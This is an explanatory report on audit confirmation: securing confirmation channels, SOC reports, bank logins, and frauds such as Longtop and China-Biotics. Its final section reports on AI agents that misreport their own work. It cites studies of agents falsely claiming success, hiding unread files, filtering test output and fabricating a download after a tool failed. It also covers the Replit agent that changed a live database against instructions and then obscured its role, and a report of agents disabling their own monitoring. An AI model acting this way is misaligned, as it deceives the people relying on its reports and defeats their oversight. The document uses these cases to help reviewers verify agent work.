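Suppose a platform's staff must telephone every new bank, on a number from a banking regulator's register, before adding it to the platform's list. This control is well designed, but to find out whether it works, someone has to check a sample of the banks added during the year for evidence that staff made the calls. If the procedure instead told staff to call a number supplied by the applicant, the control would be badly designed, however carefully they followed it.

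Most companies have no power over a platform that somebody else runs, and becoming an ordinary customer would not normally give them any. A company that owns the platform might have that power. Thomson Reuters owns Confirmation, so an auditor of Thomson Reuters who wanted to use the platform would have to find out whether the company's managers could interfere with the replies.

### SOC reports and bridge letters

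A platform can hire an independent auditor to examine its controls and write a SOC report for its customers. Few audit firms could inspect the platform's computers themselves, and a platform with thousands of such customers could hardly let them all try. A "type 1" report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date. A "type 2" report also covers how they worked over a period, so it is much more useful for the second check.

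The auditor has to check that the report covers the controls that matter for confirmations. A report on the security of the platform's data centre may not cover how the platform decides that a bank is genuine. SOC reports also list precautions that the platform's customers need to take, called complementary user entity controls. For example, an audit firm may have to cancel the logins of employees who leave. If it forgets, a former employee could still open banks' replies, even though the platform's own controls work as the report describes.

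The dates the SOC report covers also matter. Suppose it covers the year to September 30, and the furniture maker's auditor sends the bank a request through the platform on January 12. The report gives the auditor no evidence about the platform's controls after September 30. A bridge letter, or gap letter, covers part of the time since then. The PCAOB describes it as a letter from the independent auditor who wrote the SOC report, typically running to the end of the latest calendar year. Here it would stop on December 31, twelve days before the request.

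Under the PCAOB's 2022 proposal, auditors would consider whether earlier tests of the platform still held at the "period end". Under the final standard, they consider whether the tests hold for the period when they use the platform, which in this case is January. The auditor should consider how much time has passed since the tests and what the platform has changed. Some commenters asked how long a gap a bridge letter could cover, but the board set no limit. A short gap may matter little if the platform has changed nothing. But if the platform introduced a new login system on January 5, a test of the old one would give the auditor little evidence about the new one.

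The auditor should also look at who signed the bridge letter. If the platform's managers wrote it, the auditor has only their word that the controls still work.

### When a control has failed

A SOC report may describe a control that did not work. Under the 2022 proposal, an auditor could not use a platform if any information indicated that the necessary controls were inadequate. Several commenters objected that a failed control might not affect confirmations, or that the auditor might be able to address the failure by testing something else. The PCAOB agreed, and the final standard rules out the platform only if the auditor determines that the controls are inadequate and cannot address the risk through other procedures. Asking the platform's managers whether anything went wrong is not enough.

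In the PCAOB's example, the auditor learns from a SOC report that an access control is not working. Suppose the platform took weeks to cancel the logins of bank employees who had left. The auditor might find that a second bank employee has to approve every reply, and test whether that happens. The auditor could instead obtain the platform's event logs for January and check that nobody used a departed employee's login. Because the logs come from the platform, the auditor would need some reason to think an intruder could not have edited them.

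If the audited company can override the platform's controls, the PCAOB does not let the auditor compensate by doing more tests. This is sensible because the company could leave the replies alone during the tests and change a later one.

An auditor who has ruled out a platform should send the request another way or, if that is impossible, perform alternative procedures. The 2022 proposal did not include this fallback. Commenters pointed out that an auditor could then be unable to confirm cash as required if the bank answered only through a platform the auditor was not allowed to use.

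### What PCAOB staff found in 2022

Some audit firms had used platforms without checking them. In March 2022, the PCAOB (2022) announced a staff publication on the subject and said that some firms had not considered whether they still controlled their requests and replies. The announcement does not give the number of firms.

Ho's *New PCAOB Resource Covers Audit Firm's Use of Service Providers* reports that other firms had obtained SOC reports but had not evaluated them properly. The staff also found firms that had not considered the period a report covered, had overlooked other controls, or had not coordinated their procedures well enough, as quoted in The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Auditing Firms About Risks of Using Outside Service Providers*. Many firms checked platforms centrally, so without good coordination, head office and the team working on one company's audit could each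 assume that the other was checking the January gap.

The old AS 2310 did not mention intermediaries, which may explain some of the neglect. The staff thought the duty to keep control of confirmations applied anyway. They suggested that firms ask platforms what had changed since the last SOC report, evaluate the precautions expected of customers, and communicate with the platform periodically. Ho notes that these suggestions were not official staff guidance, but firms had a reason to take them seriously. In June, the PCAOB's *Staff Overview for Planned 2022 Inspections* (2022) said inspectors planned to look at how auditors kept control of confirmations, including those sent through service providers.

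When the PCAOB proposed adding the checks to the standard that December, one commenter objected that they would create significant extra work and that auditors did not commonly assess intermediaries this way. The PCAOB answered that the audit firms' manuals its staff had reviewed generally already covered such assessments, and that the commenters had offered no evidence of significant extra work.

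That answer is convincing for a firm that follows such a manual, but less so for the firms that had made no check at all and would have to start. Starting need not take much work, because the PCAOB lets a firm's national office evaluate a platform's controls for all its audits. The team on each audit then considers whether the results cover the dates when it used the platform. The third check is harder to centralise, because a platform that is independent of one client may be owned by another.

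### Reading the bank's records directly

For cash and receivables, an auditor can read an outside party's records directly instead of requesting a confirmation, for example through a read-only login issued by the bank. The PCAOB considers this evidence "at least as persuasive" as a confirmation because the auditor sees the information first-hand.

The auditor can often see the transactions behind the balance as well. Suppose the furniture maker borrowed $2 million on December 30, put it in the account and repaid it on January 2. The bank could truthfully confirm a balance of $2.4 million on December 31 without mentioning either transfer. An auditor who read the account history would see both and could ask what they were for.

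As with a confirmation, the auditor has to consider whether the outside party has any incentive to mislead. This matters more for a customer's records than for a large bank's, because a customer might be helping the company invent sales.

It is better for the bank to issue the login. If the furniture maker lends the auditor its own, the finance director may be able to limit which accounts the login shows, and can also tell the auditor where to use it. To get a separate login, the auditor has to deal with the bank, which sets up what the auditor can see. A read-only login also protects the furniture maker, because nobody can use it to move money.

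The PCAOB's rules are less specific about alternative procedures. Appendix C of AS 2310 suggests that an auditor who cannot confirm cash could view the account on the bank's secure website, but it does not specify whose login to use. An auditor could therefore follow the suggestion using the company's login and get weaker evidence.

### View-only access after Peregrine

According to Roth, Wasendorf forged both Peregrine's paper bank statements and print-outs of its online balances. After the fraud, the futures industry's regulators wanted to see the balances for themselves.

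In August 2012, Roth told the Senate committee about a proposed rule that would require brokers to give their self-regulatory organisation view-only access to customer accounts online. The organisation could then check any balance at any time "without asking the firm or the bank". The NFA also planned to collect the balances from the banks every day and compare them with the brokers' reports. It ran the comparison jointly with CME Group, which operates futures exchanges and supervises brokers.

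The comparison works as follows, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of new rules:

1. Every bank or other institution that holds customer money reports the balances to the NFA or CME each day.
2. Each broker files its own daily report of the customer money it holds.
3. A program compares the two and alerts staff if the difference exceeds a set threshold.
4. Staff investigate, contact the broker if necessary and record the outcome.

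Some differences between the broker's records and the bank's are normal. If a customer sends $3 million late on Tuesday, the broker might count it that day and the bank on Wednesday. That difference should disappear from Wednesday's comparison, whereas stolen money would still be missing. At Peregrine, a daily report from the real bank would have exposed the gap at once.

Contacting the broker in the last step is risky because the broker may give a false explanation and be believed, as happened in 2011 when the NFA accepted a false correction from Wasendorf. Daily reports make this mistake easier to catch. A broker can invent an explanation for a gap on Tuesday, but the bank's report on Wednesday will show the same gap unless the money has arrived.

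An NFA rule required brokers to have their banks report balances to a third party chosen by the NFA, as explained in the National Law Review's *National Futures Association "NFA" Sets Implementation Deadline for Phase 1* (2013). The NFA and CME first chose AlphaMetrix360, which began collecting the data in February 2013. By October its parent company was in financial trouble and had fired its chief financial officer, according to Finberg (2013), in *NFA Ousts AlphaMetrix 360 Due to Financial Woes, Monitoring System in Question*. The system covered more than 2,000 bank accounts at the time.

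The NFA told brokers that from October 29 the data would go directly to CME. It said the two organizations had been developing their own systems, and did not mention the parent's problems. Finberg attributes the change to those problems. The timing makes that plausible, but the NFA may already have planned the move. Finberg does not suggest that anyone altered the data. Still, an auditor might reasonably ask about a platform's finances as well as its controls, since a company short of money may spend less on security.

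### Why the CFTC gave up its own access

The CFTC adopted a separate rule in 2013, after the failures of Peregrine and another futures broker, MF Global. The rule let brokers keep customer money only at institutions that agreed to give the CFTC direct, read-only access to the accounts. The CFTC did not expect to use the access regularly, but wanted it for cases when staff could not get the information from the NFA and CME system or by asking the bank.

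The CFTC explained in the Federal Register that maintaining this access took a lot of work. In March 2023, brokers had more than 3,600 active accounts at about 200 banks, exchanges and other institutions. CFTC staff had to keep track of the logins, renew passwords before they lapsed, train on the different websites, and sometimes store key fobs or other security devices. Some foreign institutions could not provide online access and offered to email statements instead. In more than ten years, the staff never needed to use the access for regulatory purposes.

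The CFTC abolished the requirement in a rule published in January 2025. The CFTC's *Fact Sheet and Q&A* (2024) also cites a potential cybersecurity risk. Logins for thousands of accounts could attract thieves even if the logins could not move money, because they would reveal who held how much and where. Only the NFA and the derivatives exchange Eurex commented on the change, and both supported it. The NFA was in effect recommending its own system, but its argument was reasonable because the daily comparison already used balances directly from the banks.

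As a simpler safeguard, the CFTC still requires institutions that hold customer money to agree to let regulators examine the accounts and to answer their questions promptly and directly. The broker authorises this in advance, so the bank does not need to ask the broker again. Such an authorisation would have given U.S. Bank grounds to ignore Wasendorf's 2008 instruction not to confirm balances. But the authorisation is part of a letter that the bank signs, and Wasendorf had forged a letter of that kind too, so the regulator has to check with the bank that the letter is real.

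The CFTC's experience is not a strong argument against read access in an ordinary audit. An auditor whose client has six bank accounts would have only a few logins to manage. A large audit firm with thousands of clients might have the same difficulties as the CFTC, and might prefer that the banks send it the data.

### China-Biotics and the suspected fake website

An auditor who checks a bank account online can be shown a fake website. China-Biotics was a probiotics manufacturer based in Shanghai with securities registered in the United States. In a letter of June 10, 2011, its auditor, BDO, said it had reviewed the company's bank account through the company's online banking, on the company's computer, and that the company had directed it to a website that BDO suspected was a fake version of the bank's. BDO also described a sales contract stamped with the seal of a company other than the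 named buyer, and a bank document about interest income that contained arithmetic errors.

Those were BDO's allegations. The SEC's action against China-Biotics was for failing to file reports. The SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2011) halted trading in October 2011 because the company had been behind with its reports since February. In February 2012, an administrative law judge revoked the registration of its securities on the same ground, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of China-Biotics, Inc* (2012). The judge's finding that the reports were late does not establish that the website was fake. Lynch reported from the appeal hearing that the company's lawyer told the commissioners it had hired a new auditor and filed all the missing reports.

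Whether or not BDO was right, the trick it described is technically easy. Anyone can build a site that looks like a bank's, put it at a similar address and fill in any balance they like. The risk depends on how much of the arrangement the company controls.

| What the auditor looks at | What the company could still do |
|---|---|
| A print-out or screenshot from the company | Change anything on it |
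| Online banking on the company's computer, with the company's login | Send the auditor to a fake website |
| The bank's real website on the auditor's computer, with the company's login | Use a login that shows only some of the accounts |
| The bank's real website on the auditor's computer, with a login from the bank | Leave out an account at another bank |

To verify that a website belongs to the bank, the auditor should start with a source outside the company. The banking regulator's public register can show whether the bank exists and may give its contact details. The auditor can then call the bank and ask for the exact web address of its online banking service. A search engine is less reliable because a fraudster can buy an advertisement that appears above the bank's real website.

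The auditor should type that address on their own computer, using their own internet connection. A company can set up its computers so that even a correctly typed address opens a fake website. It can also make those computers trust a false security certificate, so the browser gives no warning.

The padlock symbol in a browser is weak evidence that a website is genuine, even on the auditor's own computer. It means the connection is encrypted and the website controls the address shown, but the owner of a lookalike address can get a padlock too. The auditor has to compare the whole address with the one the bank gave. A successful login also proves little, because a fake website can accept any password.

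A login that appears to come from the bank needs the same care. If an email arrives with a username, a password and a link, the finance director could have written it. The auditor can call the bank on the number from the register and ask whether it issued the login.

Some banks will not create logins for auditors. In that case, the auditor can watch someone from the company log in on the auditor's computer, using the web address the bank gave. This makes a fake website unlikely, but the auditor still needs to ask the bank whether the company has other accounts or loans that the login does not show.

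## What confirmation misses when the channel is secure

Suppose the furniture maker's auditor has found the bank's real address, checked the platform and kept every message out of the company's hands. The reply is then exactly what the bank's clerk wrote, but it can still mislead the auditor if the clerk lied or the question left out something important. If the auditor wrote to a customer instead, the person who answered may not have looked at any records.

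### Longtop and its banks

Longtop Financial Technologies was a Chinese financial software company whose securities traded on the New York Stock Exchange from October 2007. Deloitte's Chinese member firm had audited it since at least 2007, according to the SEC's September 2011 court filing, *Application for Order to Show Cause and for Order Requiring Compliance*. Deloitte had given the company six clean opinions in a row and seemed close to a seventh when it went back to the banks to ask about cash again, according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011). Deloitte did not explain why it went back, but it had recently resigned from the audit of another Chinese company, China MediaExpress, partly over questions about bank confirmations, which may have made it more cautious.

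Deloitte described the results in its resignation letter, reprinted in Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff*. Auditors visited certain banks, where staff told them that:

- the bank had no record of some of the transactions;
- confirmation replies that Deloitte had already received were false;
- deposits differed significantly from the figures in those replies and in Longtop's books;
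- Longtop had significant loans that appeared in neither.

On May 17, 2011, Deloitte began a second formal round of confirmations for Longtop. Company officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. Longtop telephoned banks and claimed that Deloitte was not its auditor. Its staff seized confirmation papers at the banks, threatened to keep the auditors in Longtop's offices unless they left their files behind, and took some of the auditors' working papers. Three days later, Longtop's chairman told a senior Deloitte partner by telephone that past revenue had been fake, "so there were fake cash recorded on the books". When the partner asked who was involved, the chairman answered "senior management".

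The exchange had halted trading on May 17, when Longtop's market value was about $1.08 billion. Deloitte resigned on May 22, and the exchange delisted the company in August.

It is less certain who wrote the false replies. A column excerpted by China Digital Times says that Deloitte had obtained them directly from the banks and that they "were lies". If so, Deloitte could have checked every address and signature without finding anything wrong. Deloitte's letter reports that bank staff called the earlier replies false, but it doesn't say who wrote them, so someone outside the banks could have forged them. The SEC subpoenaed Deloitte's working papers, which might have settled the question, but Deloitte refused to hand them over, arguing that Chinese law prohibited it. The two sides later asked the court to dismiss the case without prejudice, which left the SEC free to bring it again (SEC).

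The banks' answers may have changed because Deloitte, according to RealClearMarkets, appears to have asked their headquarters this time instead of the local branches that had confirmed the cash before. Deloitte mentioned only "follow up visits to certain banks", so this is an inference, but a plausible one. A branch manager may depend on a few large depositors and can sign a false letter without changing the bank's ledger. Someone at headquarters can read the same ledger and has less reason to protect one branch's customer.

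The PCAOB staff's 2011 warning about confirming parties that depend on one customer applies to a bank branch whose largest depositor is the audited company. An auditor who doubts such a branch's independence could ask the same question of a second office that the branch manager does not control. A read-only login issued by headquarters would be better still, because a dishonest employee would have to falsify the ledger as well as the letter. An electronic platform gives less protection because an authorised clerk can still enter a false balance, though the platform can record who entered it.

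Collusion is harder to handle when the confirming party is a customer. The hotel's owner may have agreed to help the furniture maker invent a sale, and everyone at the hotel who could answer the auditor may work for that owner. The auditor then needs evidence that neither business controls, such as a carrier's delivery record. A payment from the hotel's bank account would help only if the furniture maker had not supplied the money.

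### True answers to narrow questions

A bank can also mislead an auditor without lying. Suppose the furniture maker really has $2.4 million at First Bank. In December it borrowed $1.8 million from Second Bank, moved the money to First Bank and recorded it as payments from customers. It has also pledged $1.5 million of the deposit as security for a loan to another business, so First Bank can take that money if the other business does not repay. The furniture maker's books show neither the Second Bank loan nor the pledge.

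| Question | Truthful answer | What the auditor still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| To First Bank: was the balance $2.4 million on December 31? | Yes | The pledge and the loan |
| To First Bank: has the company borrowed from you, given guarantees or pledged this account? | It has pledged $1.5 million | The loan from Second Bank |
| To Second Bank: does the company have any accounts or loans with you? | It owes $1.8 million | Whether there is a third bank |

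The first answer settles existence, because the money is there. But the company can freely spend only $900,000 of it, and without the loan it would have had only $600,000. The missing loan is a failure of completeness. The pledge comes under what the PCAOB calls rights and obligations, because it limits what the company may do with the money.

The second question takes almost no effort to add. The third is harder because if the company left Second Bank off its list, the auditor has no reason to write to that bank and has to find it some other way. First Bank's account history might show $1.8 million arriving from Second Bank, labeled as a customer payment. Board minutes might mention the loan, and in some countries lenders register their security publicly. An auditor who finds nothing has reduced the risk but has not proved that the list is complete.

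An auditor should also consider what a reply leaves out. At Longtop, the earlier replies had not identified the company's loans. If the requests asked about borrowing, the replies were false or incomplete on that point too. If the requests asked only about deposits, the replies could omit the loans without anyone lying about them.

Questions to customers can also be too narrow. The Journal of Accountancy explains that some businesses pay their bills through voucher systems that keep no running total for each supplier. These businesses may be unable to confirm a whole balance but willing to confirm a few invoices. Asking about single invoices should therefore bring more replies, but each reply covers less. For example, the hotel could truthfully confirm a $20,000 invoice without mentioning a side letter that lets it return the chairs in March and pay nothing.

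The PCAOB says that auditors should consider asking about certain terms of a risky deal, including any side agreements they have reason to believe exist. Its other examples are supplier discounts and "bill and hold" sales, in which the seller invoices goods but keeps them in its own warehouse. Several commenters thought that auditors could often read the original signed contract instead and check that both sides had carried it out. That works for terms written in the contract, but managers use secret side agreements to keep terms out of it. An investor group wanted to make the question compulsory and other commenters wanted to leave it entirely to the auditor, but the board kept "should consider".

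A customer who has promised to keep the agreement secret may still hide it when the auditor asks a broader question, but would then have to lie rather than leave it out. Some customers who would stay silent may be unwilling to sign a false statement.

### What customers do with a wrong balance

The most common problem is probably carelessness. To measure it, Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, sent confirmation requests to 412 customers of a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma. The store's accounts averaged $73. A local accounting firm lent its name and address so the requests would look like part of a real audit. Yeary deliberately sent 272 of the customers a balance that was 5 or 20 percent too high or too low.

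| What the customer received | Customers | Right answer | Wrong answer | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive request, correct balance | 70 | 57 (81%) | 0 | 13 (19%) |
| Blank form | 70 | 38 (54%) | 8 (11%) | 24 (34%) |
| Positive request, wrong balance | 136 | 63 (46%) | 42 (31%) | 31 (23%) |
| Negative request, wrong balance | 136 | 26 (19%) | 1 (1%) | 109 (80%) |

In the third row, 42 of the 105 customers who replied to a positive request showing a wrong balance confirmed it, or 40 percent. Some of the signed replies in the first row may therefore mean little, though an auditor who saw only that row would be pleased that four out of five customers replied and that every reply agreed with the books.

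Suppose an auditor sends 200 positive requests and 20 of the balances are wrong. At Yeary's rates, about nine customers would report the error, six would sign the wrong figure and five would not answer. The auditor has to follow up the five unanswered requests and may find those errors. The six signed forms are more dangerous because they go into the file as good evidence. Even if the follow-up is perfect, the auditor finds 14 errors and estimates an error rate of 7 percent instead of 10. With negative requests, about four customers would object and the auditor would assume the other 16 agreed.

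Reminders brought in more replies, but those replies were less reliable. Of the 70 customers who answered the first request about a wrong balance, 20 confirmed it, compared with 22 of the 35 who answered only after a reminder. Yeary did not test this difference, but it is hard to attribute to chance. People who need a reminder may be the least willing to look anything up, or may just want the letters to stop. Auditors should be wary of a signed pre-filled form that arrives only after a reminder.

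The blank form did better than it first appears. It shows no figure, so a customer's answer should not depend on whether the books are right, and its 54 percent can be compared with the 46 percent of customers who corrected a wrong figure. The difference could be due to chance, but a blank form gives customers no wrong figure to approve. Eight customers supplied wrong figures of their own, which would have taken an auditor some time to deal with but would not have falsely reassured them.

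Customers caught large overcharges more often than small ones, correcting 59 percent of balances that were 20 percent too high and 38 percent of those that were 5 percent too high. Overall, they were about as likely to report an error in their own favour as one against them. Negative requests did worst, but the comparison was slightly unfair because Yeary used reminders and stamped envelopes only for the positive requests.

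In four of the five earlier studies that Yeary reviewed, researchers also planted errors. Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967) altered a code number on statements from a large Minnesota bank and asked customers to compare it with their originals. Sauls (1969) raised the balances of bank borrowers by about 10 percent. Hubbard and Bullington (1972) changed balances at a petroleum distributor, most of whose customers were households buying heating fuel. Warren (1973) changed loan and savings balances at a university credit union by 5 or 10 percent.

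| Experiment | Errors caught, positive requests | Errors caught, negative requests |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls | 43% | Not tested |
| Hubbard and Bullington | 51% if too high, 46% if too low | 44% if too high, 35% if too low |
| Warren | 29% | 17% |
| Yeary | 46% | 19% |

The rates vary, but positive requests never caught much more than half of the errors, even when most customers replied. In the Minnesota experiment, 91 percent of customers answered the positive request, but about a third of all customers replied without reporting the altered number. Some of the other results are weak. Sauls's 43 percent comes from just 30 borrowers, and Hubbard and Bullington had the replies sent to the company, so customers may not have thought they were dealing with an auditor. Warren, unlike Yeary, found that people were better at catching errors that went against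 them.

In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practising auditors, who estimated detection rates 20 to 40 percentage points higher than those in the experiments. An auditor who believes that customers catch 80 percent of errors will do too little other work if the true figure is nearer 45.

Engle and Hunton (2001), *The effects of small monetary incentives on response quality and rates*, reports a much larger experiment that could update these figures, but it should carry no weight without independent support for its data. It describes 7,200 confirmations sent by four newspaper companies, some with a quarter or a dollar enclosed. The money reportedly brought more replies but lowered their quality. In 2014, James Hunton's university concluded that he had fabricated data in two other papers, and it could not determine which of the rest were affected.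 The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015). The association found no evidence that his co-authors knew.

The research on electronic confirmation does not show how many errors confirmation misses. The error rate of under 2 percent in *Automating the Bank Confirmation Process* would not include a wrong balance that a bank clerk entered and nobody noticed. The study also did not compare electronic requests with paper ones. A fair test would send requests containing the same known errors to similar respondents, both electronically and on paper.

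### Small receivables and bank balances

The experiments support the complaint that confirming some receivables is an expensive ritual. A reader's letter in *Audit Confirmation Article Falls Short* (Journal of Accountancy, 2008) describes auditors overrunning their budgets while they chase replies, usually for four to six weeks. The PCAOB cites anecdotal evidence and some research that response rates are falling. The auditor of a utility with many small accounts could spend weeks collecting signatures from customers who never checked their bills, even though their later payments would probably be better evidence.

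But all of these experiments planted errors in the genuine accounts of real customers, so none tested what happens when a company invents the customer or the whole debt. Someone who overlooks a $4 error on a clothing bill might still object to a letter claiming they owe $60,000 to a company they have never dealt with. The real foreign firms named in McKesson & Robbins's books would probably have objected. The experiments are therefore evidence against using confirmation to check the exact amount that small customers owe, but much weaker evidence against using it to test whether a large, unfamiliar customer's debt exists.

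For cash, the evidence comes mostly from frauds. In 2011, Peregrine's regulator received a genuine reply from the bank, which gave the true balance. At Longtop, a few visits to banks exposed invented cash that years of audits had missed. These cases show that a truthful bank can expose invented cash, but not how often banks answer correctly, because nobody writes up the thousands of audits in which the reply was right or the error stayed hidden.

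The PCAOB had little more evidence when it weighed the benefits of its new standard. It described the available data as limited and its own economic analysis as largely qualitative, and it expected a "relatively modest" effect overall. One commenter predicted few improvements because inspectors had mostly found auditors failing to follow the existing rules. The board replied that it was also responding to frauds that auditors had missed and to changes in practice.

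Confirmation is still more useful for cash than for small receivables, because one request to a bank can test a large sum and the bank has the answer in its ledger. Longtop is a reason not to stop at the first reply when the sum is large and the company is very important to the branch that answered. An auditor with a few hours left would probably learn more from calling the bank's head office than from sending clothing-store customers another round of reminders.

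## Evidence that an AI agent's own account of its work can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The reviewer, the person or independent system that checks the agent's work, has much the same problem as an auditor, because the account of the work usually comes from the agent itself.

Suppose the furniture maker tells an AI agent to refund the hotel $3,000 for damaged chairs and correct the books. The agent then sends a summary saying it has done both. It attaches a log of its steps, a screenshot of the payment page and the results of a test that compares the refund with the books. The agent may have written or chosen all four items, so the reviewer may have less evidence than it seems.

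### Who could have written the evidence

| What the reviewer receives | Who produced it | What the agent could have done to it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent | Written all of it |
| Log or status entry filled in by the agent | The agent | Written all of it |
| Log kept by the surrounding software | The software that runs the agent's tools | Nothing, unless it can edit the file |
| Screenshot | A browser, when the agent asks for one | Chosen the page and the moment, or made a false image |
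| Test results | A test program | Written the test, chosen which tests to run or cut the output |
| Entry in the payment company's ledger | The payment company | Caused the entry by asking for a refund, but not written it |

A log saved by the software that runs an AI agent is easy to confuse with a log the agent writes afterwards, which is just a longer summary. An AI model cannot move money by itself. It writes a request for a refund, and the surrounding software passes the request to the payment company and brings back the answer. If that software saves each request and answer as it goes, the reviewer can see whether the agent asked for the refund and what came back.

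A status entry in a fixed format is no more reliable than a prose account if the agent fills it in, even though it looks more like a machine record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined test runs of older models in which the agent could finish by entering "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents with two of the four designs entered "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

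A screenshot may show a real page before the outcome is known. For example, the payment page might read "refund submitted" a minute before the payment company rejects the refund.

Test results can also be genuine and still mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples from real software projects. One agent ran a program that looks for mistakes in code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had run on an older version. A rebuilt plug-in passed a test against a stand-in for the real service, then hung when the user tried it.

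These results are like the bank truthfully confirming a balance without mentioning a loan. The reviewer needs to know what the test covered, and in these cases the agent had chosen what to cover.

### How often agents report work they did not do

To measure false reports, researchers need to establish what happened without relying on the agent. Advani used the final state of a database, and Yang and colleagues used records of the agents' tool use. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, also used tool records, but in a controlled experiment.

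| | Advani | Smyth and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company | Reviewing every file in a set, such as computer code or mathematical proofs | Real software work for developers |
| Sample | 9,876 runs with 8 models | 1,140 runs with 12 models | 435 work reports |
| Source of the truth | The final database, compared with the correct result | Saved tool records, searched for text from each file | The conversation and tool records, read by one researcher and verified by another |
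| Result | 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%) ended with a false claim of success | 774 runs left a file unread, and 622 of those (80%) hid the gap | 162 reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim |

The percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which kind of agent is least reliable. Advani's 36 percent is a share of failures, and the agents completed most of their tasks. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 percent of all success claims were false. That figure is more useful to a reviewer who has a claim of success and doesn't yet know whether the task failed.

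The rate also varied by model and task. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13 percent of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79 percent. Nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks ended with a false claim, compared with 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may have discouraged false claims. But only one of the three groups of tasks had such a check, so some other difference could explain the low rate.

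Advani sorted the agents' closing messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". People who checked 200 of them agreed with the sorting 91.5 percent of the time. Another 361 failed runs ended with messages that the search could not classify, so the true share of false claims may be higher than 36 percent.

Smyth and colleagues gave agents long but feasible reviews, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready to release. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of runs. Of those runs, agents falsely claimed a full review in 409, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

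Grok-4.6 left files unread in 82 runs. It explicitly claimed a full review in only 8 of them, but in another 54 it did not mention the gap, although the instructions had asked agents to report what their review covered. These omissions are a problem of completeness, because a reviewer who checked every sentence of those 54 reports might find nothing false.

These reports could hide problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 percent, but their users knew that someone had to look again.

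The 80 percent figure should not be applied to ordinary office tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. They also used an AI model to sort the reports, though a fixed calculation determined which files the agents had read.

Yang and colleagues' sample is closer to everyday use, but their definition is broader because it includes claims that went beyond the evidence, some of which may have been true. A report with one such claim counts even if the rest is accurate, so the 37 percent is not a failure rate.

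Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after making real changes and passing real tests. Users can challenge only what they notice, so errors that are harder to notice are probably underrepresented. User reports have the same limitation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3 percent of the reports it studied involved an agent misstating its own actions, but this is a share of reported problems, not of tasks.

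Reading the agent's account more carefully may not help much. Advani asked five AI models to judge whether runs had succeeded. Given a false success and a real one, the best judge would have rated the false one as more doubtful about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges tended to trust confident wording. They were older models, though. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, with access to the tool records, caught 60 percent of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them.

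### False reports after a tool fails

Agents sometimes give false reports when a tool fails. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool did not work or necessary information was missing. In one group of tasks, the agent had to answer a question using a file it could not open. GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5 percent of these tasks and Kimi-K2 in 97.5 percent. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

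Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. But their definition requires only that the report claim more success than the agent achieved, and the experiment did not test whether the agents intended to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) studies false reports of completion and explicitly treats them as a mismatch between report and record rather than as evidence of intentional deception.

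Other experiments found simpler causes. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on their instructions. When the tool clearly signalled that it had failed, the agents said so. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise found that partial or misleading data led to more invented results than an outright refusal. If the payment company's system returned an empty page instead of an error message, for example, the furniture maker's agent might take that to mean the refund had gone through.

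The software that runs an agent can also cause a false report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers that commercial models gave without using a tool. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and its final answer in the same message. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, used tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and 93.5 percent with a different interface.

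That explanation does not fit Smyth and colleagues' results, because their agents had working tools and could have admitted the gap. The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look successful even when the work is unfinished, but they did not test this. The furniture maker needs to know the cause to prevent a repeat, although the hotel is missing its $3,000 either way.

### The deleted database at Replit

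AI agents also give false accounts of their work outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had denied an action it had taken, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A case from July 2025 has a fuller public record. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it changed the live database.

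*AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Lemkin discovered the problem when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. In one message, quoted in 80.lv's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that the database appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", without naming itself as the cause.

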